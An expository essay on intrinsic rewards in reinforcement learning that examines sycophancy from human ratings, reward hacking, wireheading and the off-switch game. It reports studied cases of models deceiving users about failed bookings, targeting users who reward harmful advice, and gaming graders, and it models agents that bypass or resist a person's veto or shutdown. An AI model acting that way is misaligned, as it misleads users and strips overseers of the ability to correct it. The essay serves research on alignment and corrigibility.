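# Intrinsic rewards as a quality standard independent of external feedback

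## What makes a reward intrinsic

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical scores called rewards. These usually come from outside the program, such as points in a game, test results for a piece of code, or a person's rating of an answer. An *intrinsic reward* is one the program computes from its own states, knowledge, outputs or judgement, with no outside signal at the time. Chatbot developers rely heavily on human ratings, and a program trained on ratings tends to learn what earns high ratings, which can differ from good work. Intrinsic rewards are one proposed remedy, intended to provide a standard of good work that stays the same when raters are careless, easily flattered or absent. The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where it describes the motivation of people and animals that do something for its own sake.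 Robotics researchers borrowed it for machines that explore out of curiosity, and more recently others have trained language models on their own confidence, the agreement among their own answers, or grades they give themselves.

### Agents, policies and returns

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the *reward*. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a reward to what the agent does or experiences, and training changes the policy to increase that reward. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) calls the component that applies the reward function a "critic" rather than a "teacher", because a teacher would tell the agent what it should have done, while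 a critic only scores what it did.

An agent that grabbed the largest reward at every step would often do badly, since some good results need a costly start. Its aim is therefore the *return*, the total of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after r₁ adds only about 0.35 to the return. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, starts with the undiscounted sum, which works for tasks that end, such as a game of chess. The chapter also advises designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game.

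The theory takes the reward signal as given, regardless of where it comes from. Barto counts that as a strength because a designer who wants a curious robot can write a different reward function without changing the learning algorithm.

### The critic inside the organism

In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment, which contains the critic, sends back states and rewards. Every reward in this diagram comes from outside the agent, so "intrinsic reward" looks like a contradiction.

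Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, redrew the diagram by splitting the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the animal or robot. The internal environment is inside its body but outside the part that learns from reward. The critic is part of the internal environment, and it combines sensations from the outside world with bodily needs, memories and expectations to produce the reward signal. Only the learning component is still called the "RL agent". It sends decisions to the internal environment, which turns them into actions, for instance by moving muscles. This moves the agent's boundary inward from the skin without changing the mathematics.

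In this model, a pat on the head still matters, but as a sensation that the critic has to convert into reward. The reward from drinking depends on both the water and the thirst, and recalling a memory may produce reward without any outside event. Barto and Şimşek therefore conclude in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* that, under this model, "all reward is intrinsic".

If every reward arises inside the agent, location cannot distinguish intrinsic rewards from extrinsic ones. The location of the cause cannot distinguish them either, because both kinds of reward have internal and external causes. Singh and colleagues give two examples. The psychologist Harry Harlow's monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without being given anything for it. This is a standard case of intrinsic motivation, but the monkeys' interest depended partly on the puzzles' properties.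 Food is a standard extrinsic reward, but how rewarding it is depends on how hungry the animal is.

Researchers have proposed several accounts of what a reward must depend on to count as intrinsic. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan use the example of a child doing homework to distinguish "intrinsic" from "internal". A child who works to avoid being punished by his parents has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who works because he wants a certain job as an adult has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. A child who works because he enjoys the problems has an intrinsic motive. Their technical criterion is narrower than this example suggests. A situation is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing pieces of information, as in surprise, regardless of what the information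 means.

Barto and Şimşek distinguish the two kinds of reward function by their generality. An extrinsic reward function serves one particular problem, while an intrinsic one helps the agent learn across a wide class of problems. Singh and colleagues searched by computer for the reward functions that made simulated animals most successful. By 2010 they no longer saw a clear division between the two kinds, and described a continuum from behaviour that affects evolutionary success directly, such as eating, to behaviour that affects it indirectly, such as play.

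Two other accounts are closer to how a designer works. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) treats extrinsic reward as a fixed part of the problem and intrinsic reward as part of the learning algorithm, which the designer can change. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes rewards by their inputs. An external reward uses only the state, the action and the next state, while an intrinsic reward may also use the agent's internal representations and its model of the world. The older practice of sorting rewards by source continues, for example in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which calls a reward extrinsic when it comes from the environment or from objects outside the agent.

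For questions about the quality of work, it is most useful to define intrinsic rewards by their inputs. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own states, knowledge, outputs or judgement, and on no external feedback when it is given. *External feedback* is any signal about the agent's work that originates outside the agent, such as a rating, a correction, a label or a test result. An *extrinsic reward* depends on such feedback, or on success at a task that someone else has set. This definition of intrinsic reward is broader than Oudeyer and Kaplan's. Their criterion would exclude a grade that a model gives its own essay, because the grade depends on what the essay means.

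### Three kinds of independence

People who want a reward "independent of feedback" may want any of three properties, and a reward can have one without the others.

A reward has *independence of signal* if it needs no outside input when it is given. It has *independence of origin* if outsiders did not set what it favours, and *independence from influence* if nothing the agent does to its raters can alter it. Live ratings have none of these properties, because raters supply the reward and decide what it favours, and an agent can change what they reward by pleasing, misleading or tiring them.

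| | No outside signal at payment | Content not set by outsiders | Agent cannot change it through raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Only if the dial is locked |
| Chess engine's evaluation function | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frozen reward model | Yes | No | Yes, once frozen |
| Model that grades itself | Yes | In part | Yes, but training can change it directly |

All four pass the first test, so the property it checks for is easy to satisfy. It is also the only property that the definition of intrinsic reward guarantees.

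A thermostat doesn't learn, but it has a standard by which a smaller gap between the measured temperature and the set point is better. Its sensor measures the room's temperature, but the comparison happens inside the device, so no outside verdict is involved. The owner chooses the set point, though, and if the room overheats, someone may change it. The device's own behaviour has then changed its standard by way of a person. The thermostat is also a misleading model of quality because its task is complete when the gap is zero, while good writing has no set point. Barto makes a similar distinction between searching for a particular website, which ends when the page is found, and searching for the best-tasting wine, which in principle ends only after every bottle has been tasted.

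A chess engine's evaluation function assigns a number to a position, perhaps based on the pieces left on the board and control of the centre. It needs no referee while it runs, and an opponent cannot change its score by persuasion. Programmers may have written its terms by hand, or the engine may have learned them from the results of many games, but even then the rules of chess decided what counted as a win. The function is normally an estimate of future reward, while the reward itself is the win. Singh and colleagues make the same distinction between the critic, which issues reward, and an "adaptive critic" within the agent, which learns to predict it. The two are easy to confuse because both give a running score. A designer who used the evaluation function as the engine's reward would be making the mistake Sutton and Barto warn against, which is rewarding the capture of pieces.

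A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts the reward a person would give. Developers fit it to human ratings and can then freeze it, so that it scores new work with no person present. The agent can no longer influence the raters, because their ratings are already collected, but the model still reflects their preferences, including any preference for flattery. Freezing therefore provides the first and third kinds of independence but does not change the second.

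Without the freeze, the third is lost as well. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put a reward model into the internal environment of the redrawn diagram and study what happens when it learns at the same time as the policy. They count training on human feedback among their cases. They are concerned with noise, because an undertrained reward model misleads the policy and an undertrained policy gathers poor data for the reward model. In one test, an agent moved a small window over a cluttered image to recognise a digit. It learned faster and reached higher accuracy when the reward came from a fixed, already trained model than when the reward model was still learning alongside it. This is evidence about stability, not manipulation, since the test had no raters to manipulate. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and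 colleagues study the more worrying case of an agent that learns its reward function and optimises for it in one continuous lifetime. If that function is learned from people's reactions, the agent's behaviour towards them affects what it is later rewarded for.

A model that grades itself is the hardest case to classify. A *self-grade* is a score that a model gives its own output. No person supplies the score, so there is no rater to flatter. But the model's standard for a good summary comes from text that people wrote, and usually from a grading instruction that someone typed, so the standard is only partly the model's own. If one network does both the writing and the grading, each training step that changes the writer can also change the grader. The model can then alter its standard without influencing other people, and none of the three kinds of independence rules this out.

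### Three summaries, two standards

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose an agent writes three summaries of the same article. Summary A is accurate and dull. Summary B flatters the reader and contains one made-up fact. Summary C is one word long.

| Summary | Quality | User rating | Self-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, dull | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B: flattering, one made-up fact | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
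| C: one word | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The quality column measures success at the *intended objective*, what the designers want achieved, whether or not any reward measures it. In practice nobody has that column, so the agent trains on either the ratings, which select B, or the self-grades, which select C.

A *quality standard* is the ranking of better and worse work that a reward function implies. The ratings imply the order B, A, C, while the self-grades put C first and tie the other two. This could happen if the grader deducts marks for faults it can find, because a single word contains almost nothing to fault, and a model that invented a fact may well not detect the invention afterwards. Only the order matters when choosing among finished summaries, so a user who added 0.1 to every rating would impose the same standard.

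Both columns are *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for the intended objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes one way proxies go wrong. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. For example, a user who gives high marks for a warm tone because they believe warm writers are careful is rewarding a means rather than an end.

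*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy while the intended objective stagnates or falls. Suppose an untrained agent writes summaries A, B and C equally often, with an average rating of 0.53 and an average quality of 0.47. Training on ratings might first eliminate C and leave A and B equally likely, which raises the rating to 0.75 and quality to 0.65. Further training replaces A with B, which raises the rating to 0.9 but lowers quality to 0.5. Only the second stage is reward hacking, because quality rose with the rating in the first. Training on self-grades reduces quality sooner and further. As C replaces the other summaries, the average grade rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and quality falls from 0.47 to 0.1.

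The formal definitions in the literature differ mainly in what they take as the point of comparison. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if an increase in its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. The ratings fail that test, because the step from A to B raises one and lowers the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a threshold instead. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some *base policy*, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. The verdict on B then depends on the base. Against the untrained agent, which averages 0.47, an agent that always writes B has not hacked anything; against a careful writer who always produces A, it has. C fails on either comparison. (Li and colleagues also use the phrase "reward hacking",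 but for their swap of a fixed model for a learning one, which is unrelated.)

*Wireheading* is reward hacking in which the agent controls the measurement that produces its reward, for example by overwriting the file where its grades are stored. Summary C is not an instance, because the grader runs as designed but has a bad standard. The textbook theory in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* rules out wireheading by assumption. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but it must not be able to change that computation arbitrarily, because the computation defines the task. This assumption is harder to defend when the grader shares a network with the writer, even if nobody tampers with a file.

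The two signals in the example can be combined. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a weighted sum of intrinsic and extrinsic reward as one common approach, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 to balance them. If the self-grade has weight λ and the user rating has weight 1 − λ, the totals are 0.6 + 0.1λ for A, 0.9 − 0.2λ for B and 0.1 + 0.9λ for C. B has the highest total until λ reaches about 0.73 and C has the highest after that, so no weighting selects A.

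## The argument for a standard that feedback cannot move

The argument for an intrinsic standard of quality has four premises.

1. People's ratings differ from the quality of the work they rate.
2. An agent trained to raise its ratings widens the difference, partly by influencing the people who give them.
3. Feedback is scarce or absent where agents work alone, or on problems that people cannot judge.
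4. If a reward does not take ratings as input, an agent cannot raise it by changing the ratings.

Together they give designers a reason to want a reward with independence from influence, but they do not say which reward to choose.

### Ratings and quality

Most of the evidence that ratings and quality differ concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with human advisers on 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of conduct. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the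 models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

This establishes that models flatter. To test whether people reward them for it, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read either a reply that backed them or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. Participants rated the sycophantic replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality. These replies also made them more certain that they had been right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined quarrels, and 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

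If we take the forum's verdict as the measure of good advice, participants rated the worse advice higher in the imagined quarrels. All the participants were from the United States. The experiments compared approval only with disapproval, and did not test how people would rate a reply that disagreed tactfully.

They also leave open whether the same preference appears in the data that developers train on. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of people's choices between chatbot replies. An automated grader scored how strongly each reply validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built with crowdworkers, people preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points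 in Chatbot Arena, which gathers votes from visitors to a public website, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

Much of this preference was also harmless, because the gap was often largest where the user was right. Cases where the user was wrong are more revealing. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less validating reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from how each project asked the question. A website visitor may pick the reply they personally like, while an annotator in a study of values may judge more like an adviser.

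Some raters rate flattery above quality on some questions, but I would not conclude from this that people generally do. A developer could remove part of the error by choosing different raters or asking them something different.

### What training does with a small preference

A weak preference among raters can create a strong incentive. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over a frank one 55% of the time. A policy trained only to win such comparisons should learn to flatter every time, because the flattering reply has the higher expected score, however small the margin. Developers usually limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point, and they can add other rewards that favour frankness, in which case the outcome depends on how the rewards balance.

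OpenAI upset that balance in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

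OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on user approval. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. This is limited evidence about ratings because it comes from a company's early assessment of its own mistake. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

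A controlled experiment can separate these causes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users simulated by other language models. In each round the model held conversations, the users labelled them, and training made the approved behaviour more likely. The model had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in almost all the test settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

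What the model learned depended on what won approval:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool always failed and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim success, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure about something harmful, such as trying a drug. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings, and the model learned to play down the risks.

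Only some of these cases involve influence over raters. The therapy model found users who would already approve of bad advice and gave it to them. The booking model changed what users believed, the advice model changed what they did, and both changes raised later ratings. These two cases are therefore better evidence that an agent can learn to move its raters' standard.

Williams and colleagues also made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and to treat the rest properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Mixing safety examples into training helped little, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking chats the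 trained model replaced its lies with subtler attempts to discourage users from booking.

No real person rated anything in this study, and the researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that the result needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. They also point out that paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it.

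However, sycophancy also has causes other than ratings, and removing ratings from the reward would leave them in place. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before any training on human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

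### Work that nobody can rate

The premise that feedback is scarce rests more on the nature of long or difficult tasks than on experiments. An agent that works alone for hours may take thousands of actions and receive one rating at the end, which is little help in identifying which actions were good. If the work is beyond the rater's expertise, even that rating may be uninformative.

The booking experiment is a small example of the problem. Users gave plenty of feedback, but they could not see the calls to the booking tool, so they rated only the model's report of what had happened.

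The scarcity of feedback is a reason to want a reward that can score work without it, but a weaker reason to want a standard that feedback cannot change. A frozen reward model can score work when no person is present, and automatic tests can do the same for code. An intrinsic reward has its clearest advantage on work that neither people nor tests can check, such as long, original research. But people who cannot judge the research also cannot easily tell whether the intrinsic reward is scoring it well.

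### What leaving out the ratings achieves

The last premise is true almost by definition. Let x be all the inputs to the reward function and h be the ratings. If the reward is R(x) and nothing in x depends on h, then changing h does not change the reward.

The condition about x is easy to break by accident. Suppose a model grades its own reply after reading the whole conversation, including the user's answer of "perfect, thank you". The user's approval then influences the grade, so flattery can raise it again. Grading the reply before the user sees it prevents this.

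Closing it prevents manipulation of the raters, but the standard may still favour flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an automated judge. They chose values such as supportiveness and social harmony because these were likely to make the judge favour agreement. After 1,000 training steps, models whose grading instructions emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose instructions suppressed them. The judge was a separate program, so its scores were external feedback, but a model that graded itself by the same instructions could acquire the same preference. Independence from raters also does not protect a reward from other kinds of reward hacking.

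A reward function also differs from a character that does not depend on approval. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants them to have, including a sense of security that does not depend on approval. This is an aim for how the trained model behaves and does not specify the reward used in training. A developer could pursue it entirely through human ratings, by asking raters to reward a model for keeping to a correct answer when a user objects. The reward would then depend on feedback at every step, even though the trained model gave little weight to the user's approval.

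Whether a model has such a character depends on how it behaves. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back and gave praise in proportion to merit. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

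### The overjustification effect

Psychologists have long studied a related worry, that outside rewards can spoil an interest people already have. They call this the *overjustification effect*. In the best-known experiment, published in 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett worked with nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the children who had expected the certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others.

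One explanation is that the children came to see drawing as something they did for the certificate, and another is that the promise made them feel controlled. The kind of reward also matters. A 1999 review of 128 experiments by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan found that expected material rewards reduced later interest, while praise tended to increase it. Ratings of a chatbot's answers seem more like praise than certificates, which weakens the analogy.

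The analogy with the children weakens further for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. Suppose its reward is I + E, where I is intrinsic and E comes from ratings. Removing E does not change I, because the agent draws no conclusion about why it had been working. The agent keeps doing what E rewarded if training stops then, or moves towards what I favours if training continues. The children instead drew less than children who had never received a reward.

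Competition for behaviour does carry over. While E is large, it can pull the policy away from work that the intrinsic reward I would have favoured, and the agent may stop exploring that work. This is a good reason to be careful when combining the two rewards, but it follows from the arithmetic of the sum, without evidence from child psychology.

### Feedback as a way to correct the standard

The GPT-4o episode also illustrates the main objection to the argument, which is that a standard that no feedback can move keeps its errors along with its virtues. Users' clicks helped to push the model in the wrong direction, but other feedback revealed the mistake. Expert testers had noticed something odd before the release, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days by monitoring early use, including users' reactions. Its remedies included more testers, better tests and more weight on long-term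 satisfaction.

Developers can retrain a model whose reward turns out to be wrong, if the model lets them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has an incentive to let them. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot aims to maximise value for the person, but only the person knows U. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

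Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person blocks it whenever it is bad.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define this incentive in general as

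Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision then works as free information about the sign of U.

Now take a robot that is certain the action is worth 2. Acting yields 2, and so does waiting, because a person who decides correctly will allow the action. The robot therefore gains nothing by deferring, and if there is any chance that the person will block the action by mistake, it does better to bypass them. The uncertain robot also expects 2 from acting at once. When an agent can learn nothing more about its reward, replacing an uncertain reward with its average doesn't change how the agent behaves. The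 two robots behave differently here only because the uncertain one treats the person's decision as evidence of what the action is worth.

A fixed intrinsic reward puts an agent in a worse position than the certain robot. Suppose the agent receives 5 for novelty whenever the action goes ahead, regardless of its value to the person. Acting earns the agent 5, while waiting earns it 3 on average because the person blocks the action 40% of the time. The agent therefore bypasses the person, and the average value to that person falls from 6 to 2. The person's veto reduces the agent's reward because that reward is independent of the person's approval.

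An agent that is sure of its standard can still be unsure of the facts. It can then gain by asking a person who knows more about the consequences and judges them by a similar standard. For instance, a writing program with a fixed reward for accuracy would gain from an editor who knows which of its claims are false.

### A person who makes mistakes

The worked example assumed a person who never errs. Let the person instead make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of waiting becomes

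0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is greater than 2 only while e is below 0.4. With these equal stakes, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the action is to be bad. If the robot puts the chance of a bad action at 5%, a person who errs 10% of the time is no longer worth asking. The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as the agent becomes more confident in its own judgement, including on the work beyond human expertise where the case for an intrinsic reward seemed clearest.

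How people err makes a difference too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person judges an action worth +10 correctly about 73% of the time, but one worth +1 only about 52% of the time. In the example above, waiting would still be worth about 3.3, more than the 2 from acting. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

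Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking someone whose decisions track the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it well.

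Later versions of the game change the model of the person. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance first decides the value of the action. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses only two possible preferences and a probability that the person acts rationally, much like the example here. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object to an earlier treatment in which an irrational person picks the worse option. In their model, the person makes noisy comparisons, for instance between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot learns the person's taste from them. They still find that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

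### Replies to the objection

The game suggests a way to accept correction without making approval the goal. The robot's payoff is the value of the action, and the person's decision is only evidence about that value. If the robot tricks the person into allowing a bad action, it gets −10 instead of the 0 it would have got from an honest proposal. It therefore has no reason to deceive the person to get permission, whereas an agent rewarded for the permission itself would. Designs that learn a standard from feedback without letting the agent steer the learning build on the same separation between value and approval.

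This reply works only if the robot has sensible beliefs about the person. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an objection by Ryan Carey that an agent with a wrong initial belief about a person's values or rationality may resist correction even in a framework meant to prevent it. In the example above, suppose the true odds are still 60 to 40 and the person errs 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 5. A robot that wrongly believes the action has a 95% chance of being good will act at once, for an average of only 2. It then avoids correction because of the mistake that most needs correcting. The robot also can't settle what to believe about the person from behaviour alone, because a strange choice may reflect unusual values or a lapse of judgement.

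In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain for safety's sake strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The incentive, Δ, also shrinks as the robot learns, falling to zero as its uncertainty disappears.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game consists of a single decision, and that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. The game also assumes that the person knows the value of the action. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a generalisation by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown.

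Other proposals don't rely on uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* also cites work by Nayebi (2025) on an agent with *lexicographic* preferences, which rank goals so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's more hopeful view that training which rewards deference and penalises resistance to shutdown could make acceptance of correction stable, with small errors tending to correct themselves. It also notes that no result has yet settled whether training works that way.

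An agent with an intrinsic reward could use the lexicographic design by ranking acceptance of a person's veto above the reward. The novelty-seeking agent would then wait for permission, even though waiting earns it 3 and acting would earn 5. It would also defer to a person who was usually wrong, so keeping the standard open to correction would mean losing the good work that person blocked.

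## Why an internal reward is still a proxy

An intrinsic reward needs no ratings, but somebody still has to choose what it measures, and that can differ from what the designers want. In the example of the three summaries, the self-grades put the one-word summary first even though no user was rating them. The theory of reward hacking covers such cases because it compares two reward functions regardless of where they came from.

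### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the two reward functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

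Let J₁ be quality and J₂ the self-grade. A policy π that always writes summary C has a quality of 0.1 and a self-grade of 1.0, while a policy π′ that always writes summary A has a quality of 0.8 and a self-grade of 0.7. Switching from π′ to π raises J₂ but lowers J₁, so the pair is hackable. The user ratings failed on A and B, so replacing them with self-grades only changed which summaries the proxy scores wrongly.

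A reward function can avoid hackability in two uninteresting ways. It can be *trivial*, giving every policy the same return, so it never reverses the true reward's ranking. Or it can be *equivalent* to the true reward, ranking all policies in the same order. Designers would like a simpler reward between these two, which ignores some distinctions between policies but never reverses one.

### When the order is right and the spacing is wrong

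Suppose the designers fix how the grader scores summary C. It now gives 1.0 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.1 to C, which is the same order as their qualities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. If the agent must always write the same kind of summary, the new grader is safe.

Most trained agents, though, sample their outputs from a probability distribution. One agent might always write B, while another writes A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time.

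| Policy | Average quality | Average repaired grade |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A 70%, C 30% | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The mixture is better, but the grader scores B higher. The grades put A, B and C in the right order but space them wrongly. B lies 57% of the way from C to A in quality, but 89% of the way in grade. Any mixture of A and C with a share of A between 57% and 89% is therefore better than B but scores lower. To agree with quality on every mixture, the grades would also need the right spacing, and they would then be quality measured on a different scale.

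Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem applies whenever the set of policies contains an *open set*, which roughly means that some policy in it can have all its action probabilities shifted slightly, in any direction, and remain in the set. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The condition holds for the set of all policies, the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Designers therefore can't avoid this result by considering only policies that are already good.

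The proof depends on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. F(s, a) is the policy's *visit count*, the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, every reward function has a direction in which return rises fastest. When two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. An open set of policies has room for that step, and the policies before and after it form a hackable pair.

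*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem from gradients, which describe how small changes to a policy affect its return. If the gradients of the two returns point the same way everywhere, the reward functions rank all policies alike. Wherever they differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

### A limited choice of policies

The result changes when the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has a second one that is unhackable with respect to it, and neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that would reverse some comparison. A comparison has to pass through a tie before it reverses, and stopping at the first tie gives the second reward function. For the summaries, a grader that gives 1 to A, 1 to B and 0 to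 C is an unhackable proxy of this kind. It doesn't distinguish A from B, but it never gives the worse of two finished summaries a higher score.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the small correction that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. If the agent can only choose between A and C, any grader that scores them differently ranks them either in order of quality or in the reverse order.

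The theorem shows that a safe simplification exists, but a given proxy may not be one. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It either cleans or leaves each room, so it has eight policies. Suppose the true reward for cleaning each room is 1.

- A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable.
- A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. It favours cleaning the attic, worth 1, over cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

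Giving every room the same reward can also fail. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 for each room never reverses a comparison. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy gives the attic and bedroom together a reward of 2 and the kitchen alone a reward of 1, even though the attic and bedroom are worth only 2.5.

Even the safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that omits the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, on half of days chosen at random, averages a reward of 0.5, while one that cleans only the kitchen every day earns 0 despite doing twice as much useful work.

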